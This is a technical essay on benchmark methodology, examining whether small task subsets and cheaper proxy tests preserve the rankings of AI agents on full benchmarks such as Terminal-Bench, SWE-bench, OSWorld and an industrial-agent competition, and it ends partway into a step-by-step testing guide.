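As with the best TREC topics, a chosen subset can match the full benchmark's ranking partly by luck, so a fair test needs agents whose results were not used to choose it. The risk is small when a fixed rule chooses tasks using many agents' results, because each agent then has little effect on a task's pass rate. One agent changes that rate by about one percentage point on Terminal-Bench, with 101 agents, and by almost 8 points on USACO, with 13.

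The risk is much greater when software searches for the best subset. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent try 34 ways of selecting 32 tasks from a benchmark of desktop computer work and predicting full scores from them. The coding agent had results from six models but not from a seventh. It tested each method by leaving out one of the six models at a time and predicting its score. Over the search, the error on these left-out models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model went from 3.90 points to 4.00. Leaving agents out therefore stops being a safeguard once the same left-out results have guided many rounds of improvement.

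Ndzomga used five designs, each of which selects the tasks again without the test agents' results:

1. Leave out one agent at a time.
2. Leave out one agent at a time, using only agents with the same scaffold.
3. Leave out a random fifth of the agents, and repeat this 100 times.
4. Leave out all agents with a given scaffold.
5. Choose tasks from the agents submitted up to a certain date and test them on the next one.

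The fifth design is closest to how a leaderboard works. Terminal-Bench suits it well because it had 50 agents at its launch in October 2025 and gained 51 more over the next three and a half months, in 17 types of scaffold new to the leaderboard. The HAL benchmarks offer a weaker test of new scaffolds because each has only two.

| Agents held out | Best ρ | Average ρ | Best τ | Average τ | Best R² | Average R² |
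|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| One at a time, same scaffold | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| A whole scaffold | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Later entries | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

"Best" uses the selection method that did best on each benchmark, and "average" covers all the methods. The best values are too optimistic as forecasts because nobody knows in advance which method will do best. The 30–70% rule by itself had a mean ρ of 0.947 when one agent was left out, 0.931 when a whole scaffold was left out, and 0.949 for later entries. These means exclude SciCode, where the rule barely applies.

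### Why the order holds better than the scores

Ndzomga suggests that a new scaffold changes scores in a way that mostly preserves their order. If x is an agent's score on the subset and y its score on the full set, then roughly

y = αx + β + error

A new scaffold may change α and β, which would make the score predictions inaccurate. But as long as α is positive and the errors are small, agents with higher x still have higher y.

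This explanation works only if α and β change similarly for all the agents. A scaffold that helps mainly on the selected tasks would lift its agents above others in the subset's ranking. Ndzomga acknowledges that developers tune some scaffolds to particular models, but suggests that such cases are too rare, or their effects too small, to overturn large differences in ability.

New scaffolds also can't explain the lowest R² in the table, which is 0.54 for a random fifth of the agents. Those agents mostly share their scaffolds and dates with the agents used to choose the tasks. The small size of the test groups is a more likely reason. On the HAL benchmarks, a fifth of the agents is only three to eight, and when so few agents happen to have similar scores, even modest errors give a very low or negative R². The drop in R² therefore overstates how much worse the predictions became. An average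 error in points would have been easier to interpret.

### The gain over random choice

For each benchmark, Ndzomga compared several selection methods with the same number of tasks:

- Greedy selection starts with no tasks and keeps adding the one that most improves the prediction of full scores.
- Stratified selection draws equally from ten levels of difficulty.
- Random selection uses 100 draws.

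The table gives ρ averaged over the designs.

| Benchmark | Agents | Tasks kept by the rule | 30–70% rule | Greedy | Stratified | Random (mean) | Random (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 101 | 39 of 89 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.962 to 0.991 |
| GAIA | 32 | 82 of 165 | 0.946 | 0.927 | 0.930 | 0.938 | 0.872 to 0.987 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 28 | 21 of 50 | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.902 | 0.903 | 0.695 to 0.977 |
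| USACO | 13 | 93 of 307 | 0.938 | 0.886 | 0.914 | 0.924 | 0.700 to 0.995 |
| τ-bench Airline | 26 | 28 of 50 | 0.944 | 0.834 | 0.874 | 0.860 | 0.708 to 0.957 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 38 | 15 of 45 | 0.901 | 0.869 | 0.741 | 0.780 | 0.588 to 0.910 |
| Online Mind2Web | 22 | 95 of 300 | 0.921 | 0.612 | 0.798 | 0.808 | 0.543 to 0.962 |
| SciCode | 24 | 4 of 65 | 0.736 | 0.753 | – | 0.364 | −0.189 to 0.734 |

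Without SciCode, the rule averages 0.94 and random choice averages 0.88. On τ-bench, CORE-Bench and Online Mind2Web, the rule adds between 0.08 and 0.12, about two standard deviations of the random draws. On the other four benchmarks, it adds less than 0.02, well within the variation between draws.

The three benchmarks with large gains are also the ones where success on one task is the weakest guide to success on another. The average correlation between two tasks' results is 0.30 on Terminal-Bench but only 0.03 on Online Mind2Web. In the formula for the correlation between a random subset and its full set, Terminal-Bench's figure corresponds to σ² = 0.30 and v = 0.70. With 39 of 89 tasks, the expected correlation is then

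√( (0.30 + 0.70/89) / (0.30 + 0.70/39) ) = 0.98

which matches the 0.980 that Ndzomga observed for random draws. Nearly any 39 tasks would do on Terminal-Bench, so a clever choice has little left to improve. For Online Mind2Web the same calculation gives about 0.90, and the observed value is lower still. Benchmark operators with the full table of results can work out this average correlation before deciding whether selection is worth the trouble.

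Ndzomga argues against random subsets mainly because of their worst cases. The lowest ρ for a random subset was 0.54, while the rule never fell below 0.87 outside SciCode. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each design has 100 random draws but only one result from the rule, and the lowest of many values tends to be lower even when the method is just as good. Still, relying on a single random subset of Online Mind2Web is risky, since the standard deviation of ρ between draws is 0.06.

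The paper also ranks stratified selection (0.875) above random selection (0.816), but only because the random average includes a low score on SciCode, which has no stratified result. On the seven benchmarks with results for both, random selection averages 0.885, stratified selection 0.877 and greedy selection 0.857. Greedy selection did best of all on Terminal-Bench, where results from many agents were available for choosing the subset, and worst on Online Mind2Web, where there were 22 agents.

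Most of the benefit of the 30–70% rule seems to come from leaving out the hardest tasks. Running only the easiest tasks gave 0.916 on the same seven benchmarks, close to the rule's 0.936, while running only the hardest gave 0.638 across all the benchmarks. On several HAL benchmarks, the easiest tasks are largely the ones the rule selects. On USACO, where the two sets share only 14% of their tasks, the rule's result was 0.08 higher.

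### Too few tasks in the band

SciCode breaks scientific programming problems into steps, and HAL's agents rarely solve them. Only four of the 65 tasks fall in the band. With four tasks and one attempt at each, there are only five possible scores for 24 agents, so many must tie. The rule's ρ of 0.736 is twice the random average but too low to rank agents reliably, and Ndzomga says the rule is unsuitable for SciCode.

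When fewer than 10% of the tasks are in the band, Ndzomga recommends widening it to 25–75% and then to 15–85%. Widening it doesn't help if nearly all the tasks are too hard for the agents. Another option is to run the whole benchmark. SciCode costs a median of $67 per agent, less than half as much as GAIA, SWE-bench Verified Mini or Online Mind2Web.

A new benchmark has a similar problem because it has no pass rates yet. Ndzomga says that running five to ten agents on the full set gives a usable first estimate, and that a stable one takes about 15. Estimates from ten agents are quite rough, so a task with a true pass rate of 50% would fall outside the band 11% of the time, and one with a true rate of 20% would fall inside it 32% of the time. A subset chosen this early therefore mixes the intended tasks with somewhat harder or easier ones.

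### How overlap and a wide range of agents raise the correlation

As with HAL's random subsets, overlap with the full set guarantees some agreement. For equally good agents, √(k/m) gives a correlation of 0.66 for a random 39 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. It is higher for tasks in the middle band, because their results vary most and so account for more of the variation in the full score. If V_S is the variance of the total over the selected tasks and V_R the variance over the rest, the correlation for equally good agents is

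√( V_S / (V_S + V_R) )

Each task contributes p(1 − p). If pass rates are spread evenly within the band and evenly outside it, the average contribution is 0.237 inside and 0.12 outside. Then V_S = 39 × 0.237 = 9.2, V_R = 50 × 0.12 = 6.0, and the correlation is 0.78.

So the rule would appear to beat random choice, 0.78 to 0.66, even if all agents were equally good. This built-in advantage shrinks as real differences between agents grow, but it may explain part of the gain on HAL, where most results come from a single attempt. Terminal-Bench has five attempts per task, so a cleaner test would rank agents on the subset using two attempts and on the full set using the other three. The two rankings would then share tasks but not the luck of individual runs.

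Even with a high ρ on Terminal-Bench, agents can be several places away from their full-set ranks. As at TREC, a wide range of ability raises the correlation, and a ranking of 101 agents probably contains many pairs that are easy to order. For 101 agents, a ρ of 0.98 corresponds to a Σd² of about 3,400, or a root-mean-square difference of about six places between an agent's subset rank and its full-set rank. Ndzomga doesn't report separate correlations for the leading agents, the ones most leaderboard readers want to compare.

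### Stronger agents move the band

The information formula uses the probability that one particular agent solves a task, but the rule uses the pass rate across all past agents. The two are similar for an average agent but very different for a strong one.

Suppose a new agent's ability is 2 units above that of a typical past agent on the θ scale. If past agents solved a task half the time, the new agent would solve it 88% of the time, and the task's information would drop from 0.25 to 0.105. The new agent's pass rates on tasks in the old band would range from 76% to 95%. The rule has removed all the tasks it would solve 30% to 70% of the time, because their past pass rates were about 5% to 24%.

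This affects current leaders as well as future agents, since leaders are better than average. One could compute the pass rates from only recent or leading agents, but the estimates would then be based on fewer agents.

On Terminal-Bench, the rule still reached a ρ of 0.975 for later entries, over a window of 105 days. Ndzomga observed that the selection became less suitable as new agents arrived, and a large jump in ability can quickly make the selection obsolete. The proposed safeguard is to run the full benchmark occasionally and choose new tasks if ρ falls below 0.75. That threshold is very lenient, because for normally distributed scores a ρ of 0.75 means that more than a fifth of all pairs of agents are in the wrong order.

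### A 40-task set for teamwork

Some benchmark designers search for a subset that reproduces past results instead of selecting tasks by a fixed rule. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of 240 tasks on eight aspects of teamwork, such as sharing information and refusing an unsafe request. The paper ranks 19 models in 25 configurations, with some models also run at higher reasoning effort.

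Their Lite set has five tasks for each aspect, chosen by a greedy search that added whichever task best reproduced the full score for that aspect. The 40 tasks require 17% of the full benchmark's runs, and their ranking correlates with the full ranking at τ = 0.94. That figure is too high because the search used the same 25 configurations to choose the tasks.

For a fairer test, Wu and colleagues chose the tasks using half of the configurations and ranked the other half, 40 times over.

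| Subset of 40 tasks | Agents tested | τ | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | The same 25 used to choose it | 0.94 | 2.5 |
| Chosen by the same search | The 12 or 13 held out | 0.89 | 3.3 |
| Random, balanced across aspects | The 12 or 13 held out | 0.88 | 3.5 |

The search therefore improved τ by only 0.01. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, so this is an average gain of about a third of a correctly ordered pair. Wu and colleagues conclude that with 25 configurations the choice of tasks adds little to the ranking, and that any balanced subset of this size keeps most of the order. The 0.89 may be slightly too high if two configurations of the same model were in different halves.

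### Matching the pattern of results

Aggarwal and colleagues built their benchmark to compare the speed and cost of agents that operate desktop software. Running such agents on full task sets takes a long time, so they looked for small subsets that kept the mix of easy, hard and unusual tasks.

They describe each task by a list of past agents' results on it, including partial credit. Two tasks are close together if the same agents did well on both. The search then minimizes the energy distance between the subset and the full set:

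2 × (average distance from subset tasks to all tasks) − (average distance within the subset) − (average distance within the full set)

The first term keeps the subset close to the benchmark's typical tasks, and the second rewards variety by penalizing near-duplicates. The last term is constant. The software starts from 100 different subsets, swaps tasks in and out of each until no single swap helps, and keeps the best result.

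To choose the subset size, they left out one agent at a time, selected tasks using the rest, and predicted the missing agent's score. Once every agent had been left out once, they computed the correlation ρ between the predicted and actual rankings. They chose the smallest number of tasks k for which ρ was at least 0.95 at k − 1, k and k + 1. This gave 50 of 295 tasks on OSWorld, which took 15% of the recorded running time, but 52 of 63 on its longer successor, OSWorld2.

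The 0.95 threshold was stricter for OSWorld2, which was tested with seven agents, than for OSWorld, which was tested with nine. Without ties, a ranking of nine agents can have three separate swaps of neighbours and still reach 0.95, but a ranking of seven can have only one. OSWorld2 may have needed so many of its tasks partly because it had fewer agents.

At 50 tasks, the OSWorld ranking had a ρ of 0.983, meaning that one pair of neighbouring agents swapped places. However, the authors chose this size because it passed the test, so the result is not a fully independent check.

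Aggarwal and colleagues quantify their method's gains over random choice only in score error. With 50 tasks, their method's average error was 2.16 points, compared with 4.02 for random subsets balanced by difficulty. But its error was 4.36 points with 49 tasks and 4.21 with 51, so the apparent halving at 50 was mostly luck. A comparison at 32 tasks seems more representative, with an error of 4.42 points for their method, 5.08 for balanced random subsets and 5.95 for purely random ones.

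The tasks that distinguish agents change as agents improve. The 50 OSWorld tasks were chosen using nine agents that included much weaker models, and few of those tasks still distinguish the strongest agents. Among the configurations later run on them, four tied at 91.6% and another six tied at 89.6%, one task behind. These ten included models from four companies. Repeating the test would not separate them much better, because five runs of GPT-6 Astra gave identical scores on 48 of the 50 tasks. The full set might not separate them either, since leading agents now solve most of OSWorld.

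### Using the record of how agents worked

A verdict of pass or fail leaves out most of what happened during a run. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, also used agents' trajectories, the logs of the files they opened, the edits they made and the steps they took. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model summarizes each past trajectory in a fixed format, without judging whether the solution was correct.
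2. An item response model estimates the difficulty of each task and how well it separates agents, using the summaries to adjust both for individual runs.
3. The software groups tasks by pass rate and picks the most informative ones from each group, up to 10% of the benchmark.
4. A new agent runs only those tasks. The model estimates its ability and predicts its chance of success on all the others.

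A version of the model that uses the summaries helps train a second version that doesn't, so the prediction for a new agent needs no trajectories from tasks the agent hasn't run.

Duan and colleagues tested this on four versions of SWE-bench, holding out a quarter of the agents at a time. They compared it with seven other methods based on item response theory but did not report results for random subsets. For scores, though, one can calculate the expected error of a random subset. If an agent solves a fraction p of all m tasks, its score on k random tasks has a standard error of √( p(1 − p)/k × (m − k)/(m − 1) ), and the average absolute error is about 0.8 times that. The last row of the table assumes p = 50%, where the error is largest.

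| | Lite | Verified | Full | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 500 | 2,294 | 730 |
| Agents | 35 | 70 | 14 | 14 |
| Held out each time | 8 or 9 | 17 or 18 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
| ρ | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.991 | 0.974 |
| τ | 0.836 | 0.872 | 0.956 | 0.890 |
| Average error in points | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Expected error of a random 10%, at most | 6.9 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

On three of the benchmarks, the method probably beats simply averaging the results of a random sample of tasks. But on the full SWE-bench, where 10% is 229 tasks, that average would have about half the method's error. The seven competing methods had average errors of 13 to 29 points, much worse than random sampling should give, so beating them is weak evidence that the trajectories are worth using.

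When Duan and colleagues removed the summaries from the step that selects tasks, the average τ dropped from 0.888 to 0.860, which is a better guide to the summaries' value. On Lite, about 66 of the 595 pairs were in the wrong order instead of 49. On the full SWE-bench, four of the 91 pairs were in the wrong order instead of two, and on Pro there was no change. The gain from the summaries is consistent but modest, and it requires stored logs for every past run.

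### Smaller benchmarks for language models

Researchers developed many of these ideas on question-and-answer benchmarks, where thousands of language-model results are available. Anchor Points (2023) grouped questions that the same models tended to get right and kept one question from each group, weighted by the group's size. tinyBenchmarks (2024) grouped questions by their estimated properties under item response theory and also used it to predict whether a model would correctly answer the questions left out.

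Bowyer and colleagues found that standard regression usually does better than either. Their method picks questions that are closely related to the overall score but not to each other, then predicts the score with a ridge regression that also takes account of pairs of questions. When trained on results from 30 or 50 earlier models, it had smaller errors and higher rank correlations than the older methods on benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. Adding the same kind of regression to Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks also improved them, which means that much of their weakness was in how they predicted the score from the results. The questions Bowyer's method selected were mostly of medium difficulty, which agrees with Ndzomga's rule.

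The regression had larger errors than tinyBenchmarks when there were very few earlier models. This matters for agent benchmarks because most of those Ndzomga studied had between 13 and 38 agents. Bowyer and colleagues also advise against using such subsets for models much stronger or weaker than the earlier ones, because such models may pass or fail every selected question.

Agent benchmarks also can't be cut by as large a factor, because they have fewer tasks. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an evolutionary search to cut HellaSwag from about 10,000 commonsense questions to 50, with 95% of models staying within 5% of their original rank. The same reduction would leave two or three tasks in SWE-bench Verified and less than one in Terminal-Bench.

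## Predicting an agent ranking from a different set of tasks

If a test shares no tasks with the full benchmark, its correlation with the full ranking can't come from lucky results that count in both, as a subset's can. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) built such tests from short questions that a model answers in a single reply. The agent rankings predicted from these tests had an average ρ of 0.81 with the real ones. In one track of a competition for industrial agents, however, the rankings on public and hidden tasks correlated at −0.13.

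### How PACE chooses its questions

PACE predicts a model's scores on four agent benchmarks: GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (bug reports with images) and SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose a reported bug). It bases these predictions on the model's results on questions from 19 cheaper benchmarks of skills such as mathematics, planning and following instructions. Song and colleagues had results for 14 models on 44,238 such questions. All 14 models ran in the same scaffold, OpenHands, on the agent benchmarks.

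For each agent benchmark, the method works as follows:

1. For every question i, compute ρᵢ, the rank correlation between the models' results on that question and their scores on the agent benchmark.
2. Summarize the whole table of results as a few patterns, using a singular value decomposition. If V_cᵢ is the weight of question i in pattern c, its leverage is hᵢ = Σ_c V_cᵢ². A question with high leverage contributes a lot to the main differences between models.
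3. Pick one group of questions with the highest |ρᵢ| and another with the highest hᵢ × |ρᵢ|, for a total of 100.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the agent score from each group, and take a weighted average of the two predictions.

The agent scores are noisy, so the regression uses 300 versions of each score, made by resampling the agent benchmark's tasks. Without resampling, the average ρ drops from 0.81 to 0.66. A separate logistic regression on the same questions predicts which of two models is better.

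Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs about $595 at the paper's prices, while running it on the 100 questions chosen to predict those results costs about $2 or less. The saving applies only to new models, because someone first has to run the original models on the full agent benchmarks and on all the candidate questions.

### What 14 models can support

Song and colleagues tested PACE by leaving out one model at a time, both when choosing the questions and when fitting the regression. The intervals below, calculated with Bonett and Wright's formula, are rough because the 14 predictions come from overlapping data.

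| Agent benchmark | Average error in points | ρ | 95% interval for ρ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 0.38 to 0.94 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.90 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 0.62 to 0.97 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 0.62 to 0.97 | 90% |

With 14 models there are 91 pairs, so the average of 84% leaves about 14 pairs in the wrong order. This is too few models for finer conclusions, such as how many questions to use. The average ρ was 0.832 with 25 questions, 0.807 with 100 and 0.868 with 400.

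Leaving models out is essential here because there are so many candidate questions. Suppose a question has nothing to do with agent ability, and 6 of 13 models happen to solve it. PACE ignores the sign of ρᵢ, so the question would separate the models perfectly if those six were either the best six or the worst six. There are 1,716 ways to pick 6 models from 13, so the chance of this is 2 in 1,716. Among 44,238 such questions, about 50 would separate the models perfectly by luck. Testing on the left-out model exposes such questions. The average ρ for Lasso, a standard regression that also selects questions, fell from 0.99 on the models used to fit it to 0.46 on left-out models, while PACE's fell from 0.91 to 0.81.

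Leave-one-out testing can also make a rank correlation too low, so zero is the wrong baseline for a useless method. A method that ignored the questions and predicted each model's score as the average of the other 13 would get ρ = −1, because leaving out a strong model lowers that average.

The test covers one new model at a time, among models much like it. Eleven of the 14 models have a related model from the same developer in the set, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so leaving out all of a developer's models at once would be a stricter test. The test doesn't cover later generations, other scaffolds, or developers who train on the chosen questions once they are public. Song and colleagues acknowledge all three limits. They also tuned some settings on held-out models, and if the final results come from those same models, they are somewhat optimistic.

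### Why different tests often agree

For SWE-bench Verified, which involves no images, 63 of the 100 questions PACE selected come from two visual benchmarks. Song and colleagues suggest that these questions separate the leading models well, whereas most of the models can already answer ordinary coding questions.

A model's results on a question can predict its agent scores even if the question tests a different skill, as long as both depend on the model's general capability. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with scores available for 23% of the model-benchmark combinations. Two factors explained over 90% of the variation between models where the data was complete. They used this structure to predict missing scores, and the predictions correctly ordered 83.8% of model pairs on the same benchmark, and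 92.1% of pairs whose scores were at least five points apart.

The 83.8% is almost the same as PACE's 84%, though the models and benchmarks differ and many of the pairs compared a predicted score with a known one. PACE's selection of questions may therefore add little beyond a general measure of ability. A comparison with 100 random questions from the same 19 benchmarks would help settle this.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted the scores of 27 models, using only data from before each model's release and a few of the model's own scores. The typical error fell from 9.20 points with one known score to 2.57 with ten. However, they counted the known scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with 25 scores, ten of them known, the median error is then the third-smallest of the 15 real errors, so 2.57 points greatly understates the typical error on the unknown scores.

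Agreement between tests also depends on the kinds of tasks. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language model configurations on 200 multiple-choice questions in each of five areas. The published scores give a ρ of 0.86 between games and spatial planning, but 0.59 between web tasks and spatial planning. Each area had the same number of questions, so most of the difference probably comes from the tasks.

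### A competition with public and hidden tasks

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. All entries used the same language model. In the planning track, teams could change the prompt and planning code. In the execution track, they could change how the agent carried out a fixed plan.

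Teams developed their entries against 11 tasks. They never saw the tasks' wording, but after each attempt they received a score and a breakdown by task. The organizers then ran each team's best-scoring entry on 11 hidden tasks. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues added the confidence intervals in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026).

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score (%) | 54.03 | 54.55 |
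| Average hidden score (%) | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| ρ between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| 95% interval | 0.35 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |
| Largest change in rank | 8 | 9 |

The competition report concludes that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance". That conclusion is too strong for 13 entries, because the interval reaches 0.45. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* more cautiously calls the result suggestive.

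The correlation of −0.13 may come from 11 entries rather than 13. With 13 entries, the t approximation gives a p-value of 0.67, but the report gives 0.71, which fits 11 better. An appendix repeats the −0.13 next to a planning correlation of 0.62 (p = 0.04). That p-value also fits a sample of 11, the number of teams ranked in both tracks. With 11 entries, the 95% confidence interval for −0.13 would be −0.68 to 0.51.

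### Explanations for a low correlation

Teams had up to 50 attempts, and the organizers picked the one with the best public score. Some of those scores were high because the team had adapted to the public tasks, and others because of luck. Either would make hidden scores lower than public ones. But the average fell by 11.3 points in planning, where the ranking held up fairly well, and by only 1.4 in execution, where it didn't. Tuning to the public tasks is therefore not an obvious explanation for the change in the execution ranking.

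Patel and colleagues argue that the agents did not overfit, because the average completion rate was 43% on public tasks and 47% on hidden ones. However, the 43% includes all the early and failed attempts, while the 47% covers only the selected entries. The average for those entries fell from about 54% on the public tasks to 47% on the hidden ones.

Even that drop is hard to interpret, because the two sets differ in how many tasks any agent could solve. Agents solved three of the public tasks in only 2 of 727 runs, and they never solved four of the hidden tasks, so the practical maximum was 8 of 11 tasks (72.73%) in the public phase and 7 of 11 (63.64%) in the hidden phase. One of the four hidden tasks, which asks what types of time series analysis the system supports, got zero on every criterion, including clarity, in all 35 runs. Patel and colleagues think the agents declined to act, but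 a grading fault could produce the same result.

The report's full task list shows that the public and hidden sets contain the same five categories in the same proportions, and that many tasks concern the same chillers. This contradicts a statement elsewhere in the report that the hidden tasks cover unseen classes of equipment. In one public task, the agent must identify which failures of Chiller 6 can be detected from its supply temperature. The hidden counterpart is the same except that it concerns temperature and power input sensors. A change this small seems unlikely to reverse a ranking by itself, although small changes in wording can affect agents.

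**Few hidden tasks.** Execution entries solved an average of 5.85 of the seven solvable hidden tasks, or 84%. If every entry had an 84% chance on each, their scores would still vary by chance with a standard deviation of

√(7 × 0.84 × 0.16) = 0.97 tasks

which is about 9 points. The same calculation for the public tasks gives about 11 points. The public leader's fall from eight tasks to five looks dramatic, but the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 1.6 tasks. A fall of three is not very surprising for an entry that was chosen because it came first.

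**Entries with nearly equal ability.** Suppose the entries' true scores had a standard deviation of 5 points. With errors of 9 and 11 points, the expected correlation would be

25 / √((25 + 81)(25 + 121)) = 0.20

and 13 entries would give −0.13 or lower about one time in seven. The standard deviation of 5 points is an assumption, but noise of this size can clearly account for the execution result without any tuning or change in tasks. The planning entries may simply have differed more. Among the 11 ranked teams, combined planning scores ranged from 32.8 to 60.0, compared with 41.0 to 57.3 for execution.

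These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different results in further tests:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning to the public tasks | Run each team's early and late entries on the hidden tasks | Public scores rise between entries, but hidden scores don't |
| A different task mix | Repeatedly run agents from outside the competition on both sets | Their public and hidden rankings also disagree |
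| Few hidden tasks | Add more hidden tasks of the same kinds | The correlation rises steadily |
| Nearly equal ability | Compare entries in pairs on many more tasks | Most differences stay close to zero |

With the existing data, someone could pool the 22 tasks, repeatedly split them at random into two sets of 11, and correlate the two rankings from each split. If these correlations were also near zero, there would be little reason to blame tuning or the task mix. If the rankings from random splits agreed much better than those from the public and hidden sets, noise alone would be a poor explanation.

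### Ranking agents by predictive validity

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* uses the competition to argue that leaderboards should rank agents by predictive validity instead of average score. It defines this as the correlation between the ranking on a benchmark's own tasks and the ranking on new ones. The proposal includes three kinds of new tasks:

- a random sample held out from the same benchmark
- a different type of equipment, such as hydraulic pumps instead of chillers
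- reworded tasks, with renamed equipment, shifted dates or irrelevant details added

A correlation describes a whole ranking, so it can't say which agent is best. The paper therefore proposes a score for each agent c:

PV(c) = αȲ_c − βσ_c − γ IQR_c

Here Ȳ_c is the agent's average score, σ_c is the standard deviation of its rank across the kinds of new tasks, and IQR_c is the interquartile range of its scores on individual tasks. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1 and are still to be fitted.

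Rewarding agents whose results hold up on new tasks makes sense, but this formula combines two quantities on mismatched scales. The average score is a fraction between 0 and 1, while σ_c is measured in leaderboard places. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, one extra place of variation would cancel a lead of about 0.11 in average score. The competition's scoring had a similar fault, as one component ran from 0 to 1 and the others from 0 to 100.

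If tasks are marked only pass or fail, a small difference in success rate can change the last term abruptly. An agent that solves 74% of tasks has an interquartile range of 1, while one that solves 76% has a range of 0. The score also uses agents' ranks on the new tasks, so testing its predictions on those same tasks would be circular, and a valid test would need another set.

### The 0.85 threshold

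The paper sets conditions under which its authors would withdraw their claim. Their main prediction is that rankings on old and new tasks will correlate at less than 0.85 for at least two of the three kinds of new tasks. If this prediction fails, leaderboard rankings transfer well enough and the concern is "moot". Stating this in advance is good practice, and the authors say the existing evidence is too thin to confirm their position.

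However, a correlation below 0.85 doesn't show that agents fail to generalize, because using too few tasks would also lower the correlation. For normally distributed scores, reaching a ρ of 0.85 requires the standard deviation of the true scores to be about 2.5 times that of the error in each ranking's scores. With an error of 10 points, as in the competition, the true scores would need a standard deviation of 25 points. A smaller, noisier study would therefore be more likely to find a correlation below 0.85, even if agents did generalize.

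The number of agents matters too. The planning interval reaches 0.87, so that track doesn't establish a correlation below 0.85. The execution interval lies below 0.85, but noise could be the reason. Showing that a correlation is above 0.85 also takes many agents. The whole 95% interval would exceed 0.85 with about 20 agents if the observed ρ were 0.95, and with about 120 agents if it were 0.90.

A better test compares the correlation between old and new kinds of tasks with the correlation between two random samples of the old kind, using the same agents and the same number of tasks. If both correlations are 0.70, the benchmark is too small, but there is no sign that rankings fail to transfer to the new tasks. If the random samples correlate at 0.95, a correlation of 0.70 between old and new tasks would be strong evidence that rankings don't transfer.

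Whether a correlation of 0.85 is high enough also depends on the decision. It corresponds to a τ of about 0.66, far below the 0.9 convention at TREC, and leaves about 17% of pairs in the wrong order. PACE's average is slightly lower, at 0.81, but such a cheap test could still help a developer choose which of many training checkpoints to run on the full benchmark. Neither correlation would be high enough to choose between the top two agents.

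## How to run the test, step by step

The test starts with a table of every agent's result on every task. One table is enough to compare a subset with the full benchmark, but comparing rankings before and after a correction requires two, one with the old verdicts and one with the new.

### 1. Name the decision

Someone who wants to drop the weaker half of 40 candidate agents needs roughly the whole ranking, while someone buying one agent only needs to identify the winner or a group of agents that are all good enough.

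| Decision | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Whole order | ρ and τ-b |
| Winner | How often the same agent comes first when the tasks are resampled, and its paired lead over each rival |
| Leading group | Which agents are significantly worse than the leader in each ranking |

The decision also determines which conditions count as noise. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, suggest averaging over conditions that the reported result doesn't name and reporting separate results for those it does. On a set of science questions, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no worked examples and led by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging the two settings gives Qwen2-1.5B a 6.4-point lead and hides the reversal. Leaderboard entries for agents usually name the scaffold, so this rule would mean reporting results for each scaffold separately.

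### 2. Set the limit in advance

Choose the lowest acceptable agreement before looking at the comparison. One way is to start from the largest share of agent pairs that the subset can put in the wrong order and still be good enough for the decision. If that share is one in ten, τ must be at least 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.95 for normally distributed scores.

The tester should also write down the coefficient, the resampling method, and whether the claim concerns one pair of agents or all of them. When *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* treated all 45 pairs among the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified as one family, no interval excluded zero, not even for the 5 pairs that had looked stable when judged separately.

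### 3. Score every agent on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty mostly cancels when the scores are compared. Hardy and colleagues point out that this works only if both agents are scored on the same tasks with the same weights. Otherwise, an agent can rank higher just because its tasks were easier.

Public leaderboards often lack results for some agents on some tasks. In AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs, Llama 3.3 had no runs on one of the four groups of tasks. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* therefore compared the four agents on only the other three groups, with equal weights. The order stayed the same, but the leader's success rate fell from 33.9% to 30.0%.

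You need to either run the missing tasks or leave them out for every agent. Crashes and timeouts also need one rule for all agents, and it's worth checking that the grader ran.

### 4. Compute ρ and τ-b

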